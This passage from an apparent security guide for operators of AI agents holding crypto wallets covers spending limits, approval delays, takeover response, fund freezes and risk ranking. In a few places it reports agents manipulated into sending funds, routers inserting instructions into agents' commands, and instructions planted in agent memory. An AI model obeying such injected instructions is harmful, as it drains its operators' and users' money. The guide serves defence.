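- It has to cover approvals as well as transfers, because an approval moves nothing on the day but lets another program take tokens later.
- It has to apply to the wallet as a whole. If each API key has its own allowance, a login that can create keys can create allowances.
- If the agent trades, it needs a limit on losses from bad trades too, since selling an asset far below its price loses money without sending any to a stranger.
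- People have to refill the wallet by hand. With automatic refills Dana would still lose at most $2,000 a day, but the total would stop at $410,000 instead of $10,000.

Many operators could set a much lower limit than Dana's. At the average x402 payment of five and a half cents, an agent that buys data could make 90 purchases a day on a $5 limit. A reasonable method is to run the agent for a few weeks and set the limit a little above its highest legitimate spending in a day.

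An agent that trades with its whole treasury can't use this method, because a tight limit would stop it from doing its job. Its operator should assume that they can lose everything the agent can reach if someone takes it over, and decide how much to give the agent on that basis.

### Who may change the limit

The table shows why the agent's own credential should never be able to change the policy. Dana's personal login still has to be able to change it, and someone could steal that login.

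One remedy is to require a second person's approval, so that an intruder with Dana's login can request a higher limit but can't approve it. The second person may still approve a fraudulent request that looks genuine, as the signers did at Bybit, and if the change takes effect at once, there is no time to correct the mistake.

The other remedy is to let Dana's login raise the limit alone but delay the change by 48 hours and send everyone on the team a message about it. An intruder who holds the login for 12 hours loses it before the higher limit takes effect. As with a wait on account recovery, somebody has to read the message in time to cancel the change, and the intruder may have deleted it from Dana's inbox.

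Each remedy covers the other's failure, so it makes sense to use both and let only other people approve a higher limit, and only after a delay. Whether this rule works depends on four details.

1. The delay has to be longer than the time the team needs to notice a takeover and stop it, including at weekends. In the domain hijacks of 2026, Steakhouse needed about four hours to regain its account and eth.limo's registrar about five and a half. Those teams were watching closely. Two days is a sensible minimum for a small team, and three if nobody reads alerts on a Sunday.
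2. Shortening the delay, replacing an approver and adding a recipient have to go through the same approval and the same wait. Otherwise an intruder can change one of those first.
3. Lowering the limit or pausing the wallet should take effect immediately and need only one person. If an intruder misuses the pause, Dana loses a day's work.
4. The second person's approval has to depend on accounts that Dana's can't open. A colleague whose approval arrives in a mailbox that Dana administers isn't really a second person.

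An operator who works alone can ask a friend or a lawyer to hold the second approval. If that isn't practical, a delay with alerts to somebody else's phone is much better than nothing.

Drift's case is the best evidence for delays, and it includes a delay that worked. After the theft, the safety system of Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, held back two transfers of stolen tokens until late July. The transfers were worth about $5.3 million at the prices in Drift's list of losses, under 2% of the total. Most of the rest had already reached wallets that the thieves controlled.

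The drawback of this rule is that if the agent finds a supplier that charges $3,000, Dana can't pay through the agent that day. She can still pay by hand from the treasury with a co-signer, which is probably the better way to make a purchase that large.

### What agent wallets and payment services can enforce

Companies that sell wallets and cards for agents offer similar controls under different names.

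| Control | What it does in a takeover | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Caps the loss per payment or per period | Whether it applies per payment or per day; whether approvals count |
| Approved recipients | Stops payments to strangers | Who can add a recipient, and how soon the addition works |
| Human approval above a threshold | Stops large payments | Whether a daily cap also applies, since many small payments add up |
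| Revocation | Ends the credential's use | Whether payments already signed still go through |

Drift's case explains the last row. Its signers had approved instructions that stayed valid, so withdrawing their access later would not necessarily have cancelled the instructions.

Coinbase's developer wallets let an operator attach a policy that restricts the size of a transfer and the addresses that may receive it. Coinbase applies the policy before it signs, so a program on the agent's server can't skip it. A cap on each transfer doesn't limit the day's total, so the operator has to confirm that another rule does.

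Stripe, the payments company, can issue virtual cards with a spending limit per purchase or per period and a list of permitted kinds of merchant. It can also let the operator's own server approve or refuse each purchase as it happens. Spending can slightly exceed a card's limit, because some merchants may collect more than the amount originally authorised, as restaurants do with tips. A card suits an agent that buys from ordinary online shops, and card payments are easier to dispute than crypto transfers.

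Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a key management service that can keep a signing key without ever releasing it. The service checks which program is requesting a signature but not how much money the transfer would move, so an operator who uses no other service has to write the spending policy in separate code. Anyone who can edit that code, or change the permissions in the AWS account, can remove the spending limit.

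Safe lets the signers of a multisignature wallet give an agent's address an allowance that renews at regular intervals. The agent can spend the allowance without asking the signers, and they can cancel it. Keeping the treasury and the agent's spending money in one wallet removes the need for refills, but a fault in the allowance feature could expose the treasury. The risks are easier to understand with two separate wallets.

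Providers revise these products often, and a page of documentation can describe a control that the operator hasn't switched on. It takes ten minutes to test the real set-up with a few dollars and a very low limit:

1. Try to pay slightly more than the limit.
2. Try to pay an address that isn't on the list.
3. Try to raise the limit with the agent's own credential.
4. Cancel that credential, then try to pay with it.

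All four attempts should fail. If the third succeeds, the operator should fix it before putting any real money in the wallet.

### Who bears the loss

Customers of these companies fared very differently. Binance said it would cover the whole theft from its own money and its emergency fund, and that it had replaced 98% of the affected tokens within two days. It reported that about $2.85 billion was frozen or blocked. In November a court in Abu Dhabi granted it a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. Binance also keeps a list of 26,000 wallet addresses linked to the theft.

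Drift couldn't do the same. It is giving victims one recovery token for each of the $295 million lost, and each token carries a claim to a share of a pool. The pool was due to start with the roughly $3.8 million left in the exchange, then grow from future revenue and up to $147.5 million of support from the stablecoin issuer Tether and other partners. Victims can cash in their tokens once the pool passes $5 million, when each would be worth about 1.7 cents, but anyone who does so gives up the rest of their claim. Circle's systems froze about $3.4 million of the $71 million in stolen USDC.

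A provider's wealth and its wish to keep customers explain these outcomes better than any contract does. A company that can absorb a loss often chooses to do so, as Trust Wallet's owner did, while a smaller one may close, as Step Finance did. Operators also can't expect the police and token issuers to pursue $4,000 as hard as they pursued $6 billion.

Business software contracts commonly exclude losses caused by a customer's stolen credentials, and they often cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over some recent period. If Dana pays $50 a month and her contract caps liability at a year's fees, she could recover at most $600 of a $10,000 loss, even if the provider was entirely at fault. Custodians' insurance often covers theft from the custodian's own systems but not a withdrawal someone made with the customer's login.

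Before funding the wallet, the operator should get written answers on who covers the loss from a transfer caused by the provider's staff or systems, by an outsider using the operator's stolen login, by an outsider using the agent's API key within the daily limit, or by the agent's own mistake. The operator will usually bear the loss in the last three cases, so the daily limit should be an amount it can afford to lose twice.

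## Noticing a takeover and regaining control

With a spending limit in place, an intruder's takings depend on how long the takeover lasts. The eth.limo domain hijack of April 2026 is a useful case because eth.limo published the time of each step (in US Eastern time):

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 April, 19:07 | An intruder gained control of eth.limo's account at its registrar, easyDNS |
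| 18 April, 02:23 | The intruder changed the nameservers, and downtime alarms woke the team |
| 03:57 | The intruder changed the nameservers again |
| 07:49 | easyDNS gave the team its account back and reversed the changes |

The intruder held the account for 12 hours and 42 minutes. The team didn't notice for the first 7 hours and 16 minutes. It then took another 5 hours and 26 minutes to regain control, and couldn't prevent the second nameserver change during that time.

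### Setting alerts beforehand

Nothing visible to the public changed before 02:23, so watching the website, the nameservers or the certificate logs would not have shortened the quiet period.

| Alert | When it could first have reached eth.limo |
|---|---|
| Notice from the registrar that someone had recovered the account or changed its sign-in | About 19:07, or earlier if the registrar had written before granting the request |
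| Regular check that the team can still sign in | At the next check, if the intruder had changed the password |
| Comparison of the nameservers with a saved list | 02:23 |
| Downtime alarm | 02:23, when it did go off |
| New certificate in the public logs | Never, because the intruder apparently obtained none |

A notice from the registrar could have given eth.limo almost all of the seven hours before its nameservers changed to respond, but its timeline doesn't mention one. web3secnews had its account locked ten minutes after receiving such a notice from its own registrar. Even if eth.limo had needed an hour, it would have finished six hours before the change. Only the provider can send this alert, so the operator should test it by changing something harmless, such as a contact phone number, and noting who is notified and how soon.

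The downtime alarm may have worked partly by luck. DNSSEC made many resolvers return errors during the hijack, which probably set off the alarm. A simple monitor checks only that a website answers, so a working copy of the site might have passed the check. Comparing the domain's nameservers with a saved list catches the change whether or not the site answers.

An agent that holds assets needs a few alerts of its own. The wallet provider can report payments to new recipients, refused payments and any request to change the spending policy. A small program can compare the social account's published posts with the agent's log of what it sent. Any post missing from the log came from somebody else. An unexplained loss of service on a team member's phone should also raise an alert, because it can be the first sign of a SIM swap.

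Every alert should reach two people through a channel that doesn't depend on the operator's domain, and urgent alerts should ring their phones even at night. If there are too many alerts, people will start to ignore them.

### Pausing the agent

The operator should first decide whether to pause the agent, without waiting to learn the cause. Pausing for a false alarm usually loses some hours of work, while waiting for certainty can lose a full day's spending limit or the trust of every follower. The Block reported that CoW Swap, for example, paused its backend even though it believed the backend was secure. It helps to have a written rule that one warning sign is enough reason to pause, that anyone on the team may pause the agent alone, and that restarting it takes two people.

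Switching off the agent's program is not enough, since an intruder who has copied its keys can use them from another computer. The pause has to happen at the companies that accept those keys:

1. Freeze the wallet, or cancel the credential that lets the agent spend.
2. Cancel the access token that lets it post.
3. Cut the server off from the network, but don't delete it.
4. Copy the logs from the server, the dashboard and each provider before anyone rebuilds anything.

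The logs are the only way to find out later whether someone stole access or misled the model. Outsiders still don't know which happened to aixbt. Whoever responds to the takeover should use a device and login that the intruder is unlikely to have access to, such as a colleague's. If the agent trades, the team should decide in advance who will close its open positions by hand, because they can still lose money while the agent is paused.

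### Freezing stolen money

If money has already left, whom to call depends on where it went. For a bank transfer, the victim should call the bank that sent the money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to ask that bank for a recall or reversal and for a "hold harmless" letter or letter of indemnity. The letter promises to cover the receiving bank if the reversal proves wrong. Victims should then file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with the details of the receiving accounts. A bank account takeover can involve 50 or more transfers to several banks at once, so the complaint should list every transfer.

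The FBI's Recovery Asset Team passes qualifying complaints to the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. If the money has moved, the team can follow it to the next account. In August 2025, a home buyer sent more than $449,000 to a fraudulent account. The buyer's attorneys made no progress with the receiving bank, but when the FBI asked, the bank held the full amount, which was still in the account.

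In 2025 the team handled 3,900 such cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%, according to the FBI. The rate was 61% for transfers within the United States and, by subtraction, about 52% for transfers abroad.

These odds are good, but they apply only to the cases the team took on. The FBI received just over a million complaints that year, so about one in 260 led to a freeze request, and the frozen money equalled about 3% of all reported losses. Many of the other complaints concerned crypto, small sums or money that was long gone. The figures count frozen money, some of which may never reach the victims.

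### What stablecoin issuers and exchanges can do

*Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that during the Binance theft in October, Tether froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes and Circle froze $1.1 billion. In all, almost half of the stolen money was frozen.

Other victims did much worse. After thieves took $388 million from the exchange Bitget in September, the two issuers froze about $318,000, less than a tenth of 1%. Gizmodo (2026) reports that the attackers in April's Drift theft moved about $232 million in USDC from one blockchain to another through Circle's own transfer service, and Circle didn't stop them. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that a private company freezing funds at its own discretion would face a "moral quandary", according to Fortune. His concern is reasonable, since a company that can freeze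 a thief's money on request can also freeze a critic's. However, thieves can move money long before a court can order a freeze.

Circle has since loosened its rule. Torpey (2026), in *Stablecoin Giant Tether Reportedly Sought a 20% Cut to Return Stolen Crypto*, reports that the requirement on its website changed in May from a court order to a legal order from a government authority. The US government and Binance both asked for the October freezes, so those freezes don't show that Circle would act for a private victim alone. Smaller victims have often had trouble. New York prosecutors complained to US senators in January that Circle refused police requests without a court order, while Tether grants some of them, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists.

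An operator whose agent loses a few thousand dollars in USDC should therefore report it to the police at once and ask them to contact the issuer. The report should give the token, amount, time, transaction ID, and sending and receiving addresses. If the thief sends the coins to an exchange, the exchange can hold the account, but investigators have to find the money there in time. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said further recovery from the Binance theft now depends on this, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

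Getting frozen tokens back can take years. Thieves stole $50 million from the Singaporean exchange Bittok in June 2020, and Tether froze some of it. According to emails that Bloomberg reviewed, a lawyer for Tether later told the company that had bought Bittok to expect a 20% fee on anything returned. Bittok still hasn't received the frozen money. Torpey notes that 20% is not an official Tether rate, and Tether says its fees help pay legal costs. Issuers froze about $9 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, and Tether froze more than $7 billion of that. In its whole history, Tether has returned $1.2 billion to victims and police. These totals cover different periods and cases, so they can't be used to calculate a recovery rate, but most frozen money clearly hasn't been returned yet.

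A freeze can also hit the wrong wallet. Daodu (2026) writes in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to hackers, and that an address that has received stolen funds may be frozen next. An agent that accepts payments from strangers should keep its savings at a different address from the one that receives those payments.

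Scammers also target theft victims by promising to recover their money for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, although that figure may include some losses from the original thefts. Some of the scammers posed as the FBI's complaint center. An operator should ignore any unsolicited offer to recover stolen money.

### Warning followers

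Followers need an early warning through a channel the attacker doesn't control. CoW Swap lost control of its website but not its X account, where it posted its first warning at 15:41 UTC, 47 minutes after the hijack began. While still investigating, it told people not to use the service, and it confirmed the cause about 43 minutes later. The attackers kept the domain for several more hours, so most of the danger was still ahead when the warning went out.

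The same delay would have been too long for Andy Ayrey's followers, because the wallet behind the false token had already sold its holdings by then. He also had to post his warnings from a spare account and from Truth Terminal's, so followers had to judge whether warnings from a less familiar account were really his. An operator can avoid this by naming the backup channel in the main account's profile and on the website, and by posting on that channel occasionally.

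eth.limo had help from a well-known user. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, told his followers to avoid eth.limo pages and pointed them to another way of reading his blog, as ForkLog reports. An operator could arrange in advance for two or three trusted accounts to repeat a warning.

After a takeover, a company should first tell users what to stop doing and explain the cause later. In a later update, CoW Swap told users to cancel any approvals made after 14:54 UTC, so that they could check their own transactions. It opened a temporary version of its site at a new address and urged extreme caution about other websites and social media accounts, according to The Defiant's *CoW Swap Domain Locked Due to Security Issue* (2026). Impostors can also exploit the aftermath. Before an outside firm emailed victims to verify their identity for repayment, CoW DAO promised to announce what sender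 details to expect.

### Contacting providers and replacing credentials

While one person writes the warning, another should call the providers, starting with whoever holds the money, then the email company, the registrar, the mobile carrier, the social platform and the hosting company. The caller should ask each provider to lock the account before asking to regain access. A lock does little harm if the caller is mistaken, so a provider can grant it on less proof.

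Locking an account also keeps its owner out. web3secnews was locked out of its account for a week, during which it kept checking its nameservers for changes. The registrar unlocked the account within minutes after web3secnews threatened to complain to ICANN and told its users to move to another domain. web3secnews advises teams to get to know the registrar's security staff and authorise emergency transfers in advance, and to keep a spare domain ready. The operator should also record each provider's emergency number, the customer number and proof of ownership, and keep a copy on paper.

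Replacing credentials works from the bottom of the account access graph upwards. A new password typed on an infected laptop, or sent to an inbox the intruder still reads, is compromised at once. The order is therefore:

1. Start with a clean device.
2. Secure the email accounts, then the registrar and the carrier.
3. Secure the hosting, code and social accounts.
4. At each of these, end every session and remove unknown keys, administrators, forwarding rules, connected apps and recovery addresses before setting the new sign-in.
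5. Issue new API keys and access tokens.
6. If a private key may have leaked, create a new wallet and move the funds there.

Ayrey lost his account a second time after regaining it, so somebody should look through these lists again a day later.

### Deciding when to restart

It may not be safe to restart as soon as the accounts are recovered. Two days after eth.limo's recovery, Bortzmeyer noticed that the two companies whose nameservers the hijacker had used were still giving out the wrong records. Resolvers can cache an old nameserver for a day or two, so some visitors might still have reached those servers. CoW Swap commissioned outside audits after its hijack, according to The Cryptonomist.

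The agent also needs checking. Many agents save notes or past conversations and act on them later, so an intruder who could write to those files may have left instructions that remain after every password is changed. The operator should restore the agent's memory, code and instructions from a copy made before the intruder got in, which may be well before anyone noticed. For eth.limo, the copy would have to be from before 19:07, and a backup from the following midnight would be suspect.

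Restarting the agent is reasonable once the team knows how the intruder got in, or has closed every route that could explain it, and each provider has confirmed in writing what changed on the account and when. Two people should then agree to the restart. The agent can run for a day without permission to pay or post, then with a tenth of its usual limit, while someone compares its actions with the logs. If the cause remains unknown, the operator might keep the lower limit permanently.

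### When nobody can get in

An operator may also die, leave after a quarrel, or lose every device in a fire. The agent may then keep running until a payment card expires and the hosting or domain lapses.

Ayrey once said that he controlled Truth Terminal's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. This is sensible because a company that owns the accounts can appoint a new director and give a bank or hosting company documents to check. A blockchain can't restore access based on documents, so the company also needs enough surviving signers. For a two-of-three wallet, that means leaving the third key with someone outside the household and the office, such as a lawyer.

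Successors need written instructions that list the accounts and explain where the spare keys are and how to pause the agent. The instructions shouldn't be enough to open anything by themselves, because anyone who found them could then get in. They belong on the account access graph like any other recovery route. This preparation matters more with strict providers such as eth.limo's new registrar, which has no account recovery and so couldn't help a successor without a working key.

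A check-in rule covers the period before anyone realises that the operator is missing. If no authorised person confirms within, say, 14 days that the agent should continue, the wallet provider or a separate server cancels the agent's permission to spend and post. Missing a check-in during a holiday is annoying but does little harm.

In a 2024 experiment called TEE_HEE, the AI company Nous Research and its partners used secure hardware to keep an agent's credentials from its developers for seven days and then release them. During that week, outsiders couldn't get the credentials from the developers, but the developers couldn't correct the agent and could only switch it off.

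### Drills and written evidence

A drill shows whether the plan works with the people and devices the team actually has. Four short ones cover most of the procedure:

| Drill | How to run it | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Make a harmless account change without telling the person on duty | Time of the change, time somebody responded |
| Pause | Pause the agent from a phone, then try a small payment and a post | Time to pause, whether both attempts failed |
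| Missing person | Have a colleague regain access using only the written instructions and spare keys | Where they got stuck |
| Warning | Draft the message and get it ready on the backup channel without publishing it | Time to a usable draft, who had access |

The team should run at least one alert drill a year at night or on a weekend. If Dana, the invented operator, responds in ten minutes on a Tuesday and in nine hours on a Sunday, she should compare the nine hours with the waiting period on her wallet's spending policy. The team should tell its providers before any drill that might alarm them, and should test account recovery only on its own accounts.

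An outside reviewer, such as an investor, an insurer or an auditor, will want more than a policy document. The useful evidence is dated, comes from a system where possible, and lets the reviewer repeat the check:

- the current account access graph, with the date and the name of the person who last checked it;
- exports of the member lists, security keys and recovery settings for each account;
- the wallet's policy, with the provider's log of refused test payments;
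- the providers' written answers about support overrides and who bears a loss;
- the drill records, including failures and what the team changed afterwards;
- a list of protections that someone has switched off, with the reason and an end date;
- proof that a named successor has used their own key in the past year.

The reviewer can check some of this without the operator's help, since a registry lock shows in the domain's public record and a multisignature wallet's rules are on the blockchain. For the rest, the reviewer should choose one alert and one former team member, and ask to see what happened to each. If a year of drills produced no failures, the drills were probably too easy. The file should contain no passwords, keys or backup codes, and the operator should guard it as carefully as the map, because it lists every route to the agent's money.

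## Ranking the risks and deciding what to fix first

An operator who draws an account access graph will usually find more weak routes than they can close in a month. Which to close first depends on how many other accounts fall with each one, how often outsiders have succeeded there, how large and permanent the losses were, and what the fix costs. The operator can score the first three from 1 to 3 and add them up:

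| Score | Reach: other accounts that fall with it | Record: published cases | Loss: what such cases cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None, or only a disputed one | Little, or the company repaid it |
| 2 | One | One or two since January 2026, or only older ones | Up to about $1 million, mostly unrecovered |
| 3 | Two or more | Three or more since January 2026 | Many millions, mostly unrecovered |

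The operator first makes every fix that is free, takes under an hour and can't lock the owner out, whatever the risk's score. They then work through the remaining risks from the highest total to the lowest, starting with the one that has greater reach when two totals are equal.

### Dana's accounts, scored

Dana, the invented operator, has $400,000 in a treasury, $10,000 in her agent's wallet and a large following. Suppose she and her co-signers approve treasury transfers on the laptops they use for email, her hosting and wallet providers send reset links to her inbox, and she hasn't closed any of the routes on her map. The last row applies if she moves the treasury to a custodian.

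| Item | Reach | Record | Loss | Total | Main control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers' devices | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | A separate computer for signing | A few hundred dollars each; little lockout risk |
| Registrar | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | No manual recovery; registry lock | Days of work, a yearly fee; serious lockout risk |
| Email | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Two security keys, no weaker recovery | Two keys, an hour; some lockout risk |
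| Hosting dashboard | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Separate logins; a spending limit it can't change | An afternoon; little lockout risk |
| Phone number | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Removal from every account; carrier locks | Free, under an hour; little risk with a spare key |
| Social accounts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Security keys; a protected recovery inbox | An hour; some lockout risk |
| Wallet provider | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Daily limit with delayed increases | Free; an occasional blocked purchase |
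| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Named people, fixed withdrawal addresses | A few hours; slower withdrawals |

The scores justify putting signers' devices and support overrides at the registrar at the top. They only partly justify putting support overrides at the email company there, because no published case shows an email company's staff letting an outsider into an agent operator's inbox. Email belongs at the top because of its reach. Its record score could also be too low, since nobody has explained how outsiders got into Bankr's X account or back into Andy Ayrey's, and the records tend to list a break-in that starts in an inbox as a hijacked social account.

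The phone number comes fifth, partly because the SIM-swap losses reported to the FBI have fallen every year since 2022. Dana should still remove it on the first afternoon, after registering a spare key, because doing so is free. Another cheap change would help her more: moving the recovery addresses of her other accounts to a well-protected inbox outside her own domain. That lowers the registrar's reach score from 3 to 1 and its total from 8 to 6.

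Anyone who distrusts one of the columns can drop it and add up the rest. Signers' devices and the registrar stay at the top whichever column is dropped, though without the record column the registrar ties with email and the hosting dashboard. Without the reach column, email and the hosting dashboard fall below the phone number.

Email and the hosting dashboard have the same scores, social accounts and wallet providers are also tied, and the evidence is too thin to break either tie. The dashboard's scores rest on one case, aixbt's, in which the maintainer and the agent gave different explanations. The main wallet-provider case, Bankr's in May 2026, has no published cause. In each pair, Dana can start with whichever is more convenient to fix.

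### Thefts by cause

Security firms' counts of crypto thefts by cause provide a broader check on this ranking. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) covers April to June, and CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) covers the first half of the year. Unchained (2026) reports Blockaid's count for the same half-year, and Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report* covers 2025.

| Count | Total stolen | Compromised keys, people or infrastructure, and phishing | Faults in code |
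|---|---|---|---|
| Hacken, 2025 | $4.0 billion | 77% | 13% |
| CertiK, first half of 2026 | $1.32 billion in 344 incidents | 62%, in 96 incidents | 12%, in 204 incidents |
| Blockaid, first half of 2026 | About $1.1 billion in 212 incidents | 74% | At most 26%, in a larger number of incidents |
| Hacken, second quarter of 2026 | $764 million in 67 incidents | 88%, in 21 incidents | 11%, in 44 incidents |

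In all four counts, code faults account for a small share of the money lost, though in the 2026 counts they account for the larger share of incidents. Hacken and CertiK earn much of their revenue from auditing code, so they have little reason to play down code faults. The same pattern held in November 2026, when eleven wallet breaches took $207.6 million of the $268.2 million in losses that CertiK recorded (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*).

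The categories are less reliable than the percentages make them seem. CertiK names the thefts from KelpDAO ($291 million) and Drift ($285 million) as the main causes of its $444.5 million wallet-compromise total, but together they exceed that total, so it must count at least one of them elsewhere. CertiK's *Hack3d* for 2025 lists $1.45 billion, apparently the Bybit theft, under supply-chain attacks, while the 2026 edition calls Bybit a wallet compromise.

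The broad category also includes failures that an agent's operator would never face. KelpDAO, a crypto investment service, lost its money because transfers between blockchains depended on a single company's confirmation. A narrower measure counts only the five thefts that Hacken lists as compromised signers or keys and gives a figure for. They total about $328 million, or 43% of the quarter's losses. Drift accounts for $285 million of that total, and Humanity Protocol lost another $31 million after malware infected a device. These losses are enough to justify putting signers' devices first. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) also reports Blockaid's finding that two of the four largest thefts of the half-year came from deceiving signers.

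The registrar comes second for Dana because her other accounts depend on it and because registrars have repeatedly given customers' domains to outsiders. It would rank much lower by the counts above, since Hacken found one domain hijack among its 67 incidents and the known losses from such hijacks are small compared with Drift's. An operator whose email doesn't use the domain has less reason to rank the registrar second.

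Hacken also found that past audits, years of operation and the amount of money held did not predict which projects thieves would hit. So a wallet provider's old audit certificate is weak evidence for Dana, and she can learn more from her own test payments.

### Rare thefts that dwarf the rest

One objection to scoring risks by published cases is that counting incidents understates the few enormous thefts that cause most of the damage. Losses are concentrated in a few thefts. CertiK's mean loss for the first half of 2026 was $3.8 million, about 28 times the median of $138,703. Immunefi, a company that runs bug bounties, counted 191 attacks in 2024 and 2025, according to Coinlive. The median loss was about $2.2 million, the mean was about $24.5 million, and the five largest attacks took 62% of the money. Chainalysis found that three hacks made up more than two-thirds of the funds stolen in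 2025, according to Fortune (2025), which also reports 158,000 compromises of personal wallets that year.

These averages mean little to a hobbyist with $2,000, who can't lose more than that. The objection is serious for a firm with millions in its treasury, because a single theft could put it out of business and a score that gives weight to frequency could rank an unusual route too low. Such a firm should give a loss score of 3 to every item that could let an outsider reach the treasury, whatever its record, and block those routes before fixing the other items in order of total score.

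Smaller thefts also matter. Excluding the four largest cases, Blockaid counted about $358 million stolen in just over 200 attacks, an average of roughly $1.7 million each.

### Misled models compared with stolen accounts

Measured by total losses, the model does not look like an agent's worst weakness, even though strangers can talk to it all day. Hacken describes the theft from the Grok-linked wallet in May 2026 as the first case of its kind and puts the loss at $174,000, about 0.02% of the quarter's losses. Blockaid puts the loss at $216,000.

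That comparison is unfair because few agents have held much money, while the total includes exchanges with billions. Among agents and the companies that run them, the risks from misled models and stolen access are close. The misled models behind the Grok-linked wallet and Lobstar Wilde together sent away about $424,000. The two thefts at Bankr that involved stolen access took about $630,000, if $150,000 was the total in May. The $106,200 taken from aixbt could count toward either total. There are too few cases to tell which risk is larger for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

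The two differ more in how far the damage can spread. A misled model can spend only what the agent's credential allows, while someone with Dana's login might reach the treasury. A limit that neither the agent nor the hosting dashboard can change helps against both, so it is near the top of two of the lists below, even though the wallet provider scores only 5.

Hacken describes an April 2026 study of routers, services that pass an agent's requests to a model and can read and rewrite everything that passes between them. Some of them inserted their own instructions into agents' commands, and at least one drained a wallet. An operator who uses a router should either add it to the map, with an arrow to the agent's wallet, or connect directly to the model's provider.

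### Attacks that move faster

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes how criminals have adopted software agents built for authorised security testing. These tools search more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. But the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*) and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the tools noisy and so fairly easy to detect, for now.

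A week later the agency sounded more worried. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) followed a test in which two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours. The two posts can both be right, because the November one describes attacks the agency had seen and the December one concerns what the newest models can do. Operators can't count on attackers keeping to familiar weaknesses for long.

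The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what everyone else calls AI, because an executive order tells it to, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains. Four of its recommendations bear on the ranking:

- Close the exposures that lie on a path to critical systems before working down a general list of severe faults. This is the same idea as scoring reach.
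- Let software cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and have people review the decision afterwards.
- Replace permanent API keys with tokens that expire soon and permit one task.
- Require a person's approval before any system that reads outside material can start a payment.

Taken literally, the last recommendation would rule out most asset-holding agents, since they are meant to make payments without human approval. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent pay on its own up to a small daily limit and require a person's approval above it.

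How useful each control is depends on how fast the attack moves. According to an earlier FBI alert, reprinted as JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), some AI-assisted intruders reached privileged access in under three hours, less than half the time eth.limo's team took to notice its hijack. Hacken says that Drift's attackers emptied its vaults in about twelve minutes. A theft that fast calls for a limit or an enforced wait, which works without anyone being awake, because an alert that wakes somebody is too slow.

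The warnings also break Dana's tie between email and the hosting dashboard. The NCSC says an attacker's software can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Operators are more likely to have left keys on servers and in code than in a well-kept inbox, so an operator who hasn't searched for forgotten keys should probably start with the hosting and code accounts. Neither warning is a reason to move the registrar down, because its failures came from staff decisions, which faster scanning doesn't affect.

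### A hobbyist with $2,000

Even if the chance of losing everything were one in ten each year, the expected loss would be $200 a year. A registry lock or a custodian would be too expensive or too much trouble to justify for that amount. The hobbyist's own savings are probably worth more than the agent's balance, and the same email account often protects both.

| Order | Control | Test that it is in place |
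|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the phone number off email and social accounts, once a spare key or backup codes exist, and turn on both carrier locks | Start a password reset; the service doesn't offer to send a text. The carrier's app shows both locks on |
| 2 | Set a daily limit, such as $20, at the wallet provider | Try to pay $21, then try to raise the limit with the agent's credential; both attempts fail |
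| 3 | Give the agent its own wallet and keep personal keys off its server | Search the server for other wallets' keys and recovery phrases; there are none |
| 4 | Protect the email account with a passkey or security key | Sign in from a new browser; the password alone isn't enough |

The whole list takes an evening, and the hobbyist can stop there.

### A popular agent account with little money

Followers bear most of the loss here, so a spending limit does little to reduce it, and the social account matters far more than its score of 5 suggests. Anything that gives access to that account needs nearly as much protection, including the registrar if the recovery inbox uses the agent's domain. If the creator's own profile can move a price, the operator should apply the first two controls to it too.

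| Order | Control | Test that it is in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security keys on the social account, with no phone number in its sign-in or recovery settings | Reset the password on the team's own account; the new password alone doesn't open it |
| 2 | A recovery inbox outside the agent's domain, with two security keys | Mark the registrar as lost on the map and follow the arrows; they don't reach the social account |
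| 3 | Only the connected apps the agent needs | Cancel the posting token; the agent's next test post fails |
| 4 | An alert for posts missing from the agent's log | Publish a harmless post by hand; two people get the alert within minutes |
| 5 | A backup channel that followers already know | Ask somebody outside the team to find it from the profile; they manage in a minute |
| 6 | A registrar that doesn't reset access by hand, or a written answer about when it does | The answer names the evidence staff require, the waiting period and the addresses they notify |

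The evidence doesn't show whether the alert or the backup channel would save followers more money. A team that can do only one this week might choose the backup channel, because it also helps when a follower or a reporter is the first to notice a problem.

### A firm with a multimillion-dollar treasury

With $5 million at stake, a 1% yearly chance of total loss means an expected loss of $50,000 a year, which would pay for everything below. The firm should do the free phone-number work on the first day, as the hobbyist does. It should then add the remaining controls, starting with those that protect the routes to the treasury.

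| Order | Control | Test that it is in place |
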